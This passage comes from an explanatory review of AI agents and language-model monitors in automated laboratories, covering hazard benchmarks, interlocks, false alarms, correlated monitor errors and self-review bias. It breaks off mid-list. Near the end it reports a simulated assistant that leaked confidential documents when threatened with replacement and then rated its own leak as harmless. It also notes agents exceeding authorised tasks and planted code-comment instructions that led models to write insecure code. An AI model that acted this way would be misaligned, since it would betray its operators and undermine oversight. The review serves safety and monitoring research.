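The gap between image and text may be smaller than it looks. GPT-5 produced both the scene graphs and the correct answers from the same written scenarios, so the text is likely to contain the detail that decides the answer, while an image may show it poorly. The comparison between models is also not quite fair, because Gemini 3 Pro selected the images. It rejected 763 of the 1,970 candidates as not matching their descriptions, but some of these showed the hazard clearly. The test therefore leaves out some images that Gemini had trouble reading.

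Training can narrow the gap. The team trained three small models to write a scene graph before answering, rewarded correct answers, and steered the models' attention towards the relevant part of the image. The F1 score of the best model, Qwen3.5-2B, rose from 0.35 to 0.81 on artificial images it had not seen. On 21 real photographs, it found 7 of 13 hazards, up from 1 before training, and raised no false alarms on the 8 safe scenes.

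### Judging danger from a robot's viewpoint

*LABSHIELD* tests models on photographs of a real laboratory, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. It covers 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models answer 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a separate, more open-ended test, they list the hazards, rate the danger and plan what to do. For the most dangerous tasks, the correct plan is to refuse.

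| | Multiple-choice questions correct | Match with experts' list of unsafe factors | High-risk tasks rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.8% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 38.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 36.8% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 33.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 24.3% | 70.0% |

The middle column shows the number of factors on both lists divided by the number of distinct factors across the two lists. If the experts and the model each list three factors and two match, the score is 2/4, or 50%. Missed hazards and false ones both lower the score.

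The models were much closer to people on the multiple-choice questions than on the lists. A multiple-choice question indicates what to look for and includes the correct answer among its options, but a laboratory monitor gets no such hints. When the models misjudged a high-risk task, they nearly always underestimated the risk. Gemini 3 Pro did this in 22.9% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 32.9%, compared with 5.5% for people.

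Some of the errors came from transparent glassware. Attention maps showed that the models focused on solid, high-contrast objects and largely ignored glass. Sharper images helped, and close-up views from the wrist cameras were more useful for judging small hazards than distant ones. A laboratory monitoring a bench may therefore gain more from a second camera near the glassware than from a better view of the whole room.

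*From Sensing to Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025) tested open models and GPT models as assistants in self-driving laboratories. The GPT models accurately detected transparent vessels. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding about glass, because a model that can find a beaker when asked about it may still overlook the same beaker when checking a whole scene. No model exceeded 80% overall accuracy once it also had to follow protocols and safety rules. In several reasoning tasks, small open models matched or outperformed the GPT models. The study recommends using such models as assistants, with experts to fall back on, not as independent controllers.

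The models in these studies are no longer the newest. In November 2026, *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4. Experts wrote all 1,000 of its questions by hand, using images and videos from real laboratories. Sixty questions concern safety and correct practice, and another 60 the state of an experiment, such as whether a solid has formed in a liquid.

The models could follow the general course of an experiment on video but had trouble recognising equipment, the state of materials and safety violations. They did worst at pointing to the exact part of an object that a robot should use, such as the tip of a stopcock. Models trained specifically for science or chemistry did not consistently beat general ones.

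Lin and colleagues asked each question once, about recorded material. A monitor in a laboratory would examine the same bench thousands of times a day, giving it more chances to notice a hazard that stays in place but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Before relying on such a monitor, a laboratory could stage harmless versions of its likely faults, such as an empty beaker at the edge of a bench or dyed water left in a pipette tip. It should also run the monitor during several days of normal work and count the alarms.

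## Stopping an experiment and calling in a person

When a monitor raises an alarm, the right response depends on the experiment. A pipetting robot can usually stop where it is, but a hot reaction continues after the agent stops sending commands. Monitoring software can respond in four ways.

| Response | What happens | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a step | The command never reaches the device, and everything else continues | The laboratory can safely stay as it is | A necessary step, such as turning on the cooling, doesn't happen |
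| Pause | The run stops at a point from which it can continue | Samples keep well while they wait | Liquids evaporate, or a timed reaction runs too long |
| Abort | The run ends for good | The samples are already useless | Hot or half-mixed materials stay behind with nothing controlling them |
| Move to a safe state | The equipment carries out further steps and then holds steady | Heat, pressure or living cells are involved | Nobody has worked out the steps in advance |

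Most of the systems described so far block actions or pause equipment. LabGuard blocks a forbidden pour, the Duke filter blocks a program, and AEGIS pauses the robot. A *safe state* is a set of conditions that the equipment can maintain without further decisions until a person arrives. Some devices may have to keep running to maintain those conditions.

### Why switching everything off can be worse

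The stirred flask from the earlier example is at 60 °C, with a pump that feeds in reagent and a bath that can remove 20 W of heat. Each extra kilojoule of heat warms the mixture by 1 °C. If an alarm sounds when 0.2 moles of unreacted reagent have built up in the flask, that reagent can still release 20 kJ.

If the software cuts all power, the pump stops, but so do the bath and the stirrer. Without cooling, the remaining reagent can heat the flask to 80 °C, above the boiling point of ethanol. If only the pump stops, and the reagent reacts evenly over the next half hour, the reaction gives off about 11 W. The bath can remove all that heat, so the flask does not warm up.

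Stopping the stirrer is also dangerous, because the reagent may settle into a separate layer and react so slowly that the temperature looks normal. If someone then restarts the stirrer and the reagent reacts within a minute, it releases heat at over 300 W, far more than the bath can remove.

Cooling the flask as much as possible is not always right either, because reagent left unreacted in the cold can react when the flask warms up. A chemist therefore has to choose the holding temperature for each reaction.

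The safe state also depends on the fault. An instruction to keep stirring is useless if the stirrer has failed, and a fire or an electrical fault may justify cutting the power. In a power cut, the cooling and the stirrer will keep running only if they have a backup supply.

### What can happen in 13 seconds

In nine runs measured by Setty and colleagues, AEGIS took an average of 13.27 seconds to stop a pipetting robot after a faulty transfer. About 4 seconds went to collecting camera images and 5.5 seconds to getting the vision-language model's answer. The robot then continued to the next point in its program where it could pause, which in these tests was when it dropped the used tip.

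This delay was short enough to protect the next well because the robot changed tips after every well. In a protocol that uses one tip for several wells, the robot may start on the next well in under 5 seconds, and AEGIS would then stop the run too late to keep that well clean.

The tests did not include a chemical reactor, but in one, a pump running at 5 mL per minute would deliver about 1.1 mL during the same 13.27-second delay. If each millilitre contains 0.01 moles of the reagent above, this extra volume can warm the flask by about 1.1 °C. At 50 mL per minute, the pump would deliver about 11 mL, enough to warm the flask by about 11 °C.

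A laboratory can judge whether a delay is acceptable by comparing it with the time left before the limit, which is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of approach. Suppose the flask is 10 °C below its limit, the reagent reacts as it arrives and the cooling has failed. If the pump adds 5 mL per minute, the flask reaches the limit in two minutes, so a 13-second delay is tolerable. At 50 mL per minute, it reaches the limit in 12 seconds, before an AEGIS-style monitor could stop the pump.

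A camera and a language model are therefore fast enough for faults that mainly spoil data, such as a missing tip or a partly filled well. They can also catch a slow drift in temperature if the limit is far away. An interlock has to handle hazards that develop within seconds:

- a robot arm moving towards a person (at 0.25 metres per second, it travels over 3 metres in 13 seconds)
- an open lid on a spinning centrifuge
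- an exposed laser beam
- fast heating, or rising pressure in a sealed vessel

Setty and colleagues estimate that a smaller vision model could make their monitor three to five times faster in most cases. That would still leave a delay of 2 to 3 seconds before the robot even received the command to pause.

### Protection that does not depend on the controller

Engineers who design machine safety equipment keep a protective function independent of the system that controls the machine. Ideally, the protective function has its own sensor, its own logic and its own way to cut off the hazard. Suppose a heater's controller and its safety cut-out both use the same thermometer. If the thermometer slips out of the flask, it will measure the cool air of the room, so the controller will keep heating and the cut-out won't trip. If the cut-out has its own thermometer in the flask, it can still detect the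 overheating.

An emergency stop in software is not enough on its own. In the Toronto system built by Liu and colleagues, an emergency stop overrides all the agent's permissions. The software checks whether the stop is on before submitting a measurement, but measurements already in progress stay under the instrument's own control. None of the 12 refusals in the main test came from the emergency stop, so the test doesn't show how well the stop works.

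Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close, described in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*. They designed the system to meet Category 3 and performance level d of ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Category 3 requires that no single fault can disable the protective function. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation, on average.

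A language model helps only at the design stage, when it turns the text of the standard into a rule for engineers to verify. Fixed code then applies the rule while the robot runs:

distance to person ≥ (maximum approach speed × signal delay) + 1.5 × braking distance

Anyone closer than this distance triggers a controlled stop, in which the arm brakes under power before the power goes off. A person in the warning zone farther out makes the arm slow down.

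The signal delay covers taking an image, finding people in it and reaching a verdict. Over 10,000 cycles in three settings, it averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 57.66 milliseconds. This is over 200 times faster than AEGIS, but the delay excludes the arm's braking time.

Huang and colleagues define the braking distance as the robot's alone, but the rule is safe only if that distance also includes the person's movement. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm approaches at 0.4, and the arm needs 0.1 metres and half a second to brake. The rule requires a distance of 2.0 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.1, or about 0.27 metres, but the person walks 0.8 metres while the arm is braking.

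To survive single faults, the system has two identical computer boards that independently watch for people. The boards exchange regular signals and check each other's voltage. In tests with simulated faults, the system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in voltage in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the software waits that long to avoid false alarms.

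After a voltage drop or a lost signal, a board needed about 40 seconds to restart. The other board kept working, but a second fault during that time could have removed all protection. Two identical boards can also make the same mistake, such as missing a partly hidden person. The tests of person detection measured its speed, not how often it missed people. Huang and colleagues describe the work as a path towards meeting the standard and do not claim certification.

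### Replacing a refusal with a recovery action

Interlocks cover hazards that engineers have foreseen. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail for less predictable situations, ReGuard, which replaces a dangerous command with a safer one. They argue that refusal can itself cause harm. For example, a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the guardrail only blocks the next steering command.

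Like a control barrier function, ReGuard relies on a *margin*, the distance to a limit, such as 80 minus the temperature for a flask with a limit of 80 °C. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the guardrail responds as well as possible:

*V* = max over responses ( min over time of the margin )

If *V* is negative, no response can prevent a failure. ReGuard makes the same calculation for each proposed command, assuming the best possible response afterwards. It lets the command through if the result is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the best result.

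Suppose the flask is at 72 °C and an agent issues a command to keep feeding reagent. After one more minute of feeding, the best response would keep the peak at 78 °C, which is 2 °C below the 80 °C limit, so the guardrail allows the command. After a second minute, even the best response would let the temperature peak at 81 °C, so the guardrail has to intervene before that minute begins. A monitor that checked only whether the temperature would exceed 80 °C in the next minute might approve both minutes of feeding.

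This can rarely be calculated exactly, so Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in simulations to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate it. In the main test, the model steered a simulated car around obstacles at constant speed, using only text descriptions of the scene.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guardrail with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
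| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the general models, but only ReGuard was trained for this task. GPT-5 might do better with more time to reason.

In another test, the guardrails took over from a driving agent only when they detected danger. A version of Llama Guard that stopped the car had the fewest crashes, because the simulation ended at each stop, but it did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a recovery policy to this monitor barely helped, although the better of the two policies reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so it often triggered the recovery policy too late to avoid a crash. A laboratory that adds a recovery procedure to an existing alarm could have the same problem.

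ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery would fail. A version for chemistry would need a simulator that accurately reproduces dangerous conditions, and such a simulator may not exist for a new reaction. For known hazards, a chemist can write down the recovery steps and test them, which makes them easier to trust than a learned policy.

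The researchers also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action in these tests, so the results show only how well it phrased advice. The second driver still failed in 57.1% of runs, so a correct warning may not be enough if the person does not act on it.

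### Acting on what actually happened

After a failed step, the original plan may no longer apply. *Labference* tests whether a robot's next action fits what actually happened. It defines the acceptable next steps for each situation and counts a step as complete only when simulated measurements confirm it. It scores the choice of action and its physical execution separately.

One task is to load two equally heavy tubes into opposite slots of a 12-slot centrifuge. If the robot aims the first tube at slot 1 but it ends up in slot 2, the second tube belongs in slot 8 instead of slot 7. If the first tube falls out, the robot has to put it back before continuing. Another task is to remember which tube is which after someone moves the rack. The design includes pairs of trials with the same instructions but different outcomes, so a robot cannot pass by repeating a memorised sequence.

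So far, *Labference* reports results only for a simple version of the weighing task, in which one of four standard weights is enough to reach the target. Two vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, did much worse than the GPT-controlled system. Each was trained on 180 demonstrations and then attempted the task 50 times.

| System | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
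|---|---|---|
| GPT-driven control | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 20% | 8 of 50 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 18% | 4 of 50 |

Picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time. In one trial, the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, but π0.5 added the 100 g weight. The weight reached the pan, so a monitor that checked only for that would have approved the action.

The GPT-controlled system was accurate but slow. Each trial needed about 30 minutes of computation for about 50 seconds of movement, and the simulation paused during that computation. A real reaction would continue, and a pump running at 5 mL per minute would deliver 150 mL in 30 minutes. The ten trials also used different starting conditions from the other tests, so the comparison is only rough.

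An agent this slow should not handle the emergency itself. Fixed code can first move the equipment to a safe state, and the agent can then work out what to do next.

### Restarting after a stop

Continuing from the last completed step is convenient, but it works only if nothing changed while the experiment was stopped. A reaction may have continued, or someone may have moved a vial. VERID could safely continue this way after a communication failure because its experiment used only dyes and water.

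*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for a chemistry robot. After a stop or a crash, the software marks every unfinished run as failed, with a message about what happened. If the software crashed during a series of experiments, the robot starts up in an error state and does not resume. Someone has to submit the unfinished runs again. The software also will not run chemistry until a technician has completed the robot's setup.

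*PUDA* (2026), which describes software for connecting agents to laboratory equipment, gives the agent more freedom. After an error, the agent can read the message, inspect the current state and revise its next protocol. It can also reset a device, but only with a command that people have reviewed. Such a reset is reasonable for a disconnected sensor, but if a stirrer has stopped above a layer of unreacted reagent, the agent should wait for a chemist before resetting it.

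### Which decisions to send to a person

*PUDA* suggests human approval for commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or use up samples. In many laboratories, that would cover almost every command, far more than people can review carefully.

Approving limits once for a whole series, as the Toronto researcher did, suits routine measurements, where one more injection rarely does harm. Other decisions deserve a person's attention each time:

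- raising a limit that someone has already approved
- starting a step that cannot be undone and could injure someone
- continuing when the contents of a container are uncertain
- restarting after a safety stop

The laboratory also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Silence should never count as approval. The safe state has to last until someone can arrive, and a flask in an ice bath, for example, is safe only until the ice melts.

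A useful alert lets the person judge the situation quickly. AEGIS sends the position of the affected well, the type of fault, extracts from the model's reasoning and the location of the saved images. The software in *La Agente Óptima* can show people in the room the same view of the robot that the remote agent has. For a more detailed review, Delley and colleagues use their digital twin to match each line of code with video of the robot and a history of every well. Scientists can add notes, which go into an archive for training later agents.

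For the flask, an alert might read: "Stirrer stopped at 14:05. Feed off, cooling on. Flask at 64 °C, rising 0.2 °C per minute, limit 80 °C." The reader can work out that the flask will reach its limit in about 80 minutes if the rate stays the same. An alert that read only "Anomaly detected, continue?" would give them no information on which to base a decision.

### Why approval can fail

People miss errors even when they have the right information. In the AutoLabs tests, according to R&D World, the expert engineer overlooked both the missing stirring commands mentioned earlier and an unintended delay step that disabled a timed experiment.

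Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies of decision aids, mostly in medicine. When the aid was wrong, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without it. A chemist who sees "protocol passed" may read the protocol less carefully. Laboratories could reduce this effect by having the reviewer inspect the steps or images before seeing the monitor's verdict.

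*Alarm fatigue* develops when people hear so many needless alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded over 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false. The study did not measure how nurses' responses changed, and a laboratory will have different rates, but it shows that a monitoring system can produce many false alarms even where lives depend on it.

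A laboratory can limit the noise by sending only urgent alarms to a person's phone and collecting minor ones in a daily report. (The next section covers how to estimate the number of false alarms.)

### Records and responsibility

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and what information it had at the time. Liu and colleagues' system stores the agent's conversations, plans, tool calls and tool results, as well as the raw measurements. It links each action to the logged-in user who owns the project.

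The log should include every change to a limit, with the old value, the new value and the person who made the change. In the Toronto test, the researcher raised the injection limit outside the approval process, so a record of approvals alone would still have shown the old limit. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

Recording the requested and executed commands separately, as *Labference* does, is also useful. If a safety filter cuts a heater from 20 W to 12 W, logging only 12 W hides the agent's mistake, while logging only 20 W misstates how the flask was heated. *Safe-SDL* similarly proposes an audit trail for every stage of an operation, even if the operation fails.

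Before a run, the laboratory should name the people who approve the limits, maintain the interlocks and answer alarms at night. A name in the log is not enough to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. The project's owner may have been asleep when the agent acted, and the cause may be a limit that a colleague set too high or a software driver that used the wrong units.

Safety law places duties on employers and manufacturers, whether or not an AI agent gives the commands. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written chemical hygiene plan, which must specify when an operation needs prior approval. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. Both laws require an emergency stop to end a hazardous process quickly without creating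 additional risks, so it can't just cut the power where that would make things worse. Both exempt machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but employers' general duties to protect their workers still apply.

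## Why monitoring agents miss errors and raise false alarms

Most of the monitors described so far missed some faults in tests, and many also flagged correct work. Some causes of these errors are specific to one design, such as a camera that cannot detect water in a clear pipette tip. Others affect almost any monitor: real faults are rare, different monitors make the same mistakes, and the information they rely on can be wrong.

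### Rare faults make most alarms false

As faults become rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false, even if the detector stays the same. The first stage of AEGIS, the camera monitor for pipetting robots, gives each transfer an anomaly score. In a small test on recordings, the score caught 64% of faulty wells but also flagged 60% of normal ones. Suppose a robot fills a 96-well plate, the monitor uses the first six wells for calibration, and two of the other 90 transfers are faulty. At those rates, the monitor's first stage would flag, on average, about 53 normal wells and one faulty well.

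- Correct flags: 2 × 0.64 = 1.3
- False flags: 88 × 0.60 = 53
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.3 ÷ 54 = about 2%

In the test itself, 79% of the flags were correct, because the researchers had planted faults in 36 of the 46 wells. The general formula is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of normal wells that the detector flags, and *p* is the share of wells with a fault. In the test, *p* was 0.78, but on the plate in the example it is 0.02. Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in everyday use unless faults are about as common in both.

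The 60% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten normal wells, six of which the score flagged. The true rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. Across that range, the example plate would have 28 to 73 false flags, and 2% to 4% of all flags would be correct. More data would narrow the range, but the score would still be too unreliable to stop a robot by itself.

Half of the flags would be correct only if the detector flagged no more than about 1.5% of normal wells. A laboratory would have to run about 200 normal wells without a false flag to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low.

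This is why AEGIS has a second stage, in which a vision-language model must confirm each flag. Otherwise, as Setty and colleagues explain, an unusual but valid well, such as an empty control, could halt a good run. If the model confirmed 90% of the flagged faults and 5% of the flagged normal wells, the plate would have about 1.2 correct pauses and 2.6 false ones. About 30% of the pauses would be correct, compared with 2% of the flags.

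The improvement has a price, because the second stage cannot recover a fault that the first stage missed. In this example, the overall recall falls from 64% to 58%. (The 90% and 5% are assumptions, since the live tests were too small to measure either rate.)

The live version of AEGIS flags wells by a different rule. Its developers estimate that it sends about 16% of wells to the second stage, which would be 14 of the 90. Even if those 14 included both faults, the other 12 flags would be false.

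### When two monitors miss the same fault

A second monitor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of every 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the second monitor will catch, on average, 9 of the 10 faults that the first one misses, so both will miss 1% of all faults. But if the second monitor misses 60% of the faults that the first one misses, it will catch only 4 of those 10, and both will miss 6% of all faults.

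*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped among nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent.

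Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here, *k* is the number of models, and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

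If the two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have the same correlation *φ*, the share of faults that both miss is 0.10² + *φ* × 0.10 × 0.90.

| Relation between the two monitors' misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel | 4.5% |
| Second monitor misses 60% of the first one's misses | 6% |
| Identical | 10% |

Sentence pairs are very different from laboratory protocols, so the 4.5% is only an illustration. The real panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, while a simulation of nine independent models with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 7% to 14% of this gap, even though hard questions can cause shared errors by themselves and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on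 which people disagreed.

Shared errors also appear on factual questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. (This is a different quantity from the 60% in the example above, which is how often the second monitor misses a fault that the first has missed.)

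The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This measure includes the size and direction of each error, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's.

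A majority vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

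Setty and colleagues had a similar problem when they showed the same images to one vision-language model several times. Its errors were correlated, and the majority sometimes overruled the few answers that had correctly identified a fault. AEGIS therefore pauses if any of three assessments is a fail.

A laboratory could use separate monitors and stop the work if any of them flags a problem. This catches more faults but adds false alarms. Two independent monitors that each flag 10% of sound protocols would together stop 19% of them.

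### How models judge their own work

An agent that reviews its own work is an extreme case of shared error. It can also be biased towards what it has just done.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separated this bias from the quality of the work by having ten language models rate the same action in two settings. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something to evaluate. In the other, it appeared as the model's own earlier step, followed by a request for a rating.

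In a coding test, the model rated code changes it had written. When it saw them in a new conversation, it rated a correct change higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a change later in the same conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single answer. Ratings rose most for faulty changes, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

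The effect can be much larger. In one setting, the models wrote insecure code after reading harmful instructions that the researchers had planted in the files. The bias made a model five times as likely to approve such code. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, which came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation and was strongest when the model itself had just produced the action. A laboratory can therefore easily reduce the bias by starting a new conversation for each review.

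This bias may affect the unguided check in AutoLabs, which gives the reviewing model the full conversation with the user. That context is useful, so one compromise would be to copy only the user's messages and the finished protocol into a new conversation.

Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on stored examples can make a self-monitor look better than it is, because the bias is weak or absent when a model rates somebody else's work. The AEGIS protocol test used stored protocols, so it does not show how well a model finds faults in code it has just written.

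A related bias, *self-preference*, is a model's tendency to favour its own answer when choosing between several. It might arise in a laboratory when a monitor picks the best of several draft protocols. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human graders and with six unrelated AI judges. For most combinations of models and grading criteria, the judges favoured answers from their own model or a related one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found the same tendency in two models trained to reason step by step.

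It is uncertain how strongly LLM judges prefer their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that on hard questions, a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot tell which answer is right. The researchers tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and found that uncertainty accounted for part of the preference reported in earlier studies. Self-preference and uncertainty both lead to bad choices in a laboratory, but using a different judge may correct self-preference, while an uncertain judge needs better information.

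### Whether different models, information or code can help

Using a different model is the simplest way to make a second monitor more independent. The evidence suggests that this helps but does not stop the monitors from making some of the same errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, yet their votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so choosing a model from a different company is not enough to make a monitor independent.

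In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to choose dissimilar models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a program that shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models write with similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together.

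The researchers then used ten separate sets of test questions to measure how often two models made the same mistake, beyond what chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most overlap possible, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 on average and the most dissimilar pairs scored about half that, 0.086. The relationship between similarity and shared mistakes was modest after the researchers accounted for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers.

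Different information can help more. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small language models to judge factual claims, some of them made false by changing a number or a name. When the models saw only the claim, all three accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as independent errors would predict for changed numbers, and about 18 times as often for changed names.

Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, and no false claim was accepted by all three. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the references.

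This was a favourable test because the references were reliable and relevant. When a search program supplied the references, the models still accepted fewer false claims than they did without references, but they also rejected more true ones. A laboratory monitor would similarly benefit from a balance reading or a barcode scan if the sensor works and the measurement is relevant. A second model that reads only the same protocol has no outside evidence to check it against.

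Unanimous agreement among monitors can be misleading. Many systems call in a person only when the monitors disagree, so a fault that they all miss does not trigger a review. Zhou and Lin propose first testing a panel of monitors on claims with known answers. If its members tend to miss the same ones, even a unanimous approval should go through another check with trusted references.

Fixed code adds a different kind of protection because it does not misread a sentence the way a language model can. Wang and colleagues installed the Duke filter on the ion-trap system at the University of Maryland and ran 1,932 test programs through it. The filter stopped every program that openly violated a configured limit. But fixed code can also miss errors, for example when nobody has entered the relevant limit or programmed the type of rule needed.

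Fixed code and a language model can also fail together if they use the same wrong input. Suppose again that two monitors each miss 10% of faults, but that half of those misses come from wrong entries in a shared inventory and the other half are independent. About 5.3% of faults will then get past both monitors. A third monitor that reads the same inventory would lower this to just over 5%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%. Scanning the bottles before each run would prevent more misses than adding a fourth monitor.

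### Trusting the acting agent's own account

Some monitors judge an action mainly from the acting agent's summary of it, because the summary is shorter than the raw data. But if the agent has misunderstood its results, a monitor that reads only the summary will repeat the mistake.

When the Duke agent worked on cancelling magnetic interference, the operator found that some of the curves fitted to the data were misleading and would have overstated the improvement. To detect this, a monitor would have needed the measurements and an independent way to fit them, not just the agent's reported figure.

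Some monitors also use the agent's *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it acts. GuardAgent, for example, receives a log of the monitored agent's reasoning. A trace can reveal a mistake, such as a plan to treat a 1% solution as a pure chemical, before any command reaches the robot.

The agent writes its own trace, which may leave out whatever led to the action. Some companies also hide the full trace or supply only a summary. Changes in how a developer trains a model can make its traces less informative, so a monitor that worked well with one version may miss more errors with the next. A laboratory can safely let a worrying trace raise an alarm, but it should not approve an action just because the trace looks reasonable. It should also repeat its monitoring tests whenever the model changes.

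An agent can give an inaccurate account without intending to deceive. Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a simulated company in which an AI assistant could read and send email. When threatened with replacement, the assistant sometimes sent confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 rated some of these disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but it sometimes gave a 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own earlier action.

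In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had gone beyond their authorised tasks during software tests. These cases do not show how often a laboratory agent would do the same, but they are a good reason to check an agent's actions against device records as well as its assigned task.

### Records that no longer match the laboratory

Even an accurate record becomes outdated when a person moves a vial, a solvent evaporates, or a device restarts with different settings. A monitor that uses the old record can approve a dangerous command or block a safe one.

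For a quantity that changes gradually, the laboratory can calculate how long a reading stays useful. If a flask is 10 °C below its limit and can warm by at most 2 °C per minute, a temperature reading rules out overheating for the next five minutes, after which the monitor needs a new one. If the flask is only 2 °C below the limit, the reading is useful for one minute.

The contents of a container are harder to track, because someone can swap two bottles at any moment. An hourly update would not help much if the swap happened a minute later. It would be safer to scan the bottle immediately before the robot uses it, and to treat its contents as unknown if the scan fails.

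Mismatched clocks can cause the same kind of error. In Setty and colleagues' setup, the clocks of the robot and the monitoring computer typically differed by about 25 seconds. Without a correction, AEGIS would match each command with an image taken that much too early or too late, and might examine the wrong step or even the wrong well. The software avoids this by measuring the difference at the start of each run.

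A monitor's baseline can also be wrong from the start. AEGIS uses the first six wells of a run as its baseline and, according to Setty and colleagues, can tolerate one faulty well among them but not several. If a partly blocked tip or a badly placed camera affects most of those wells, the monitor may miss later faults and flag good transfers. A person could check the images of the six wells before the run continues, which would take only a minute or two.

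Approvals can also become outdated, like those the Duke filter keeps after operators tighten a limit. Approvals are safest when each one records the laboratory state and the limits it was based on, so that software can cancel it when either changes.

### Misleading text in logs and labels

Language models also read text that people and devices have left in the laboratory, such as log entries, error messages, file comments and bottle labels. Some of this text is wrong, and a model may treat it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues designed the Duke system for a non-malicious agent that can still issue unsafe commands after making a reasoning error or reading misleading text in a log.

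Suppose a log contains the note "Level sensor on tank 2 is faulty, ignore its alarms." The note was correct in March, but a technician replaced the sensor in April. An agent that reads the note in May may dismiss a real alarm. A monitor that reads the same log may dismiss the alarm too, and so miss the agent's error.

Someone can also write such text on purpose. In Khullar and colleagues' tests on insecure code, the harmful instructions appeared in comments that looked like notes from the software's maintainers. The same comments could have misled a second model if it had also read the files.

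A monitor has several ways to limit the damage:

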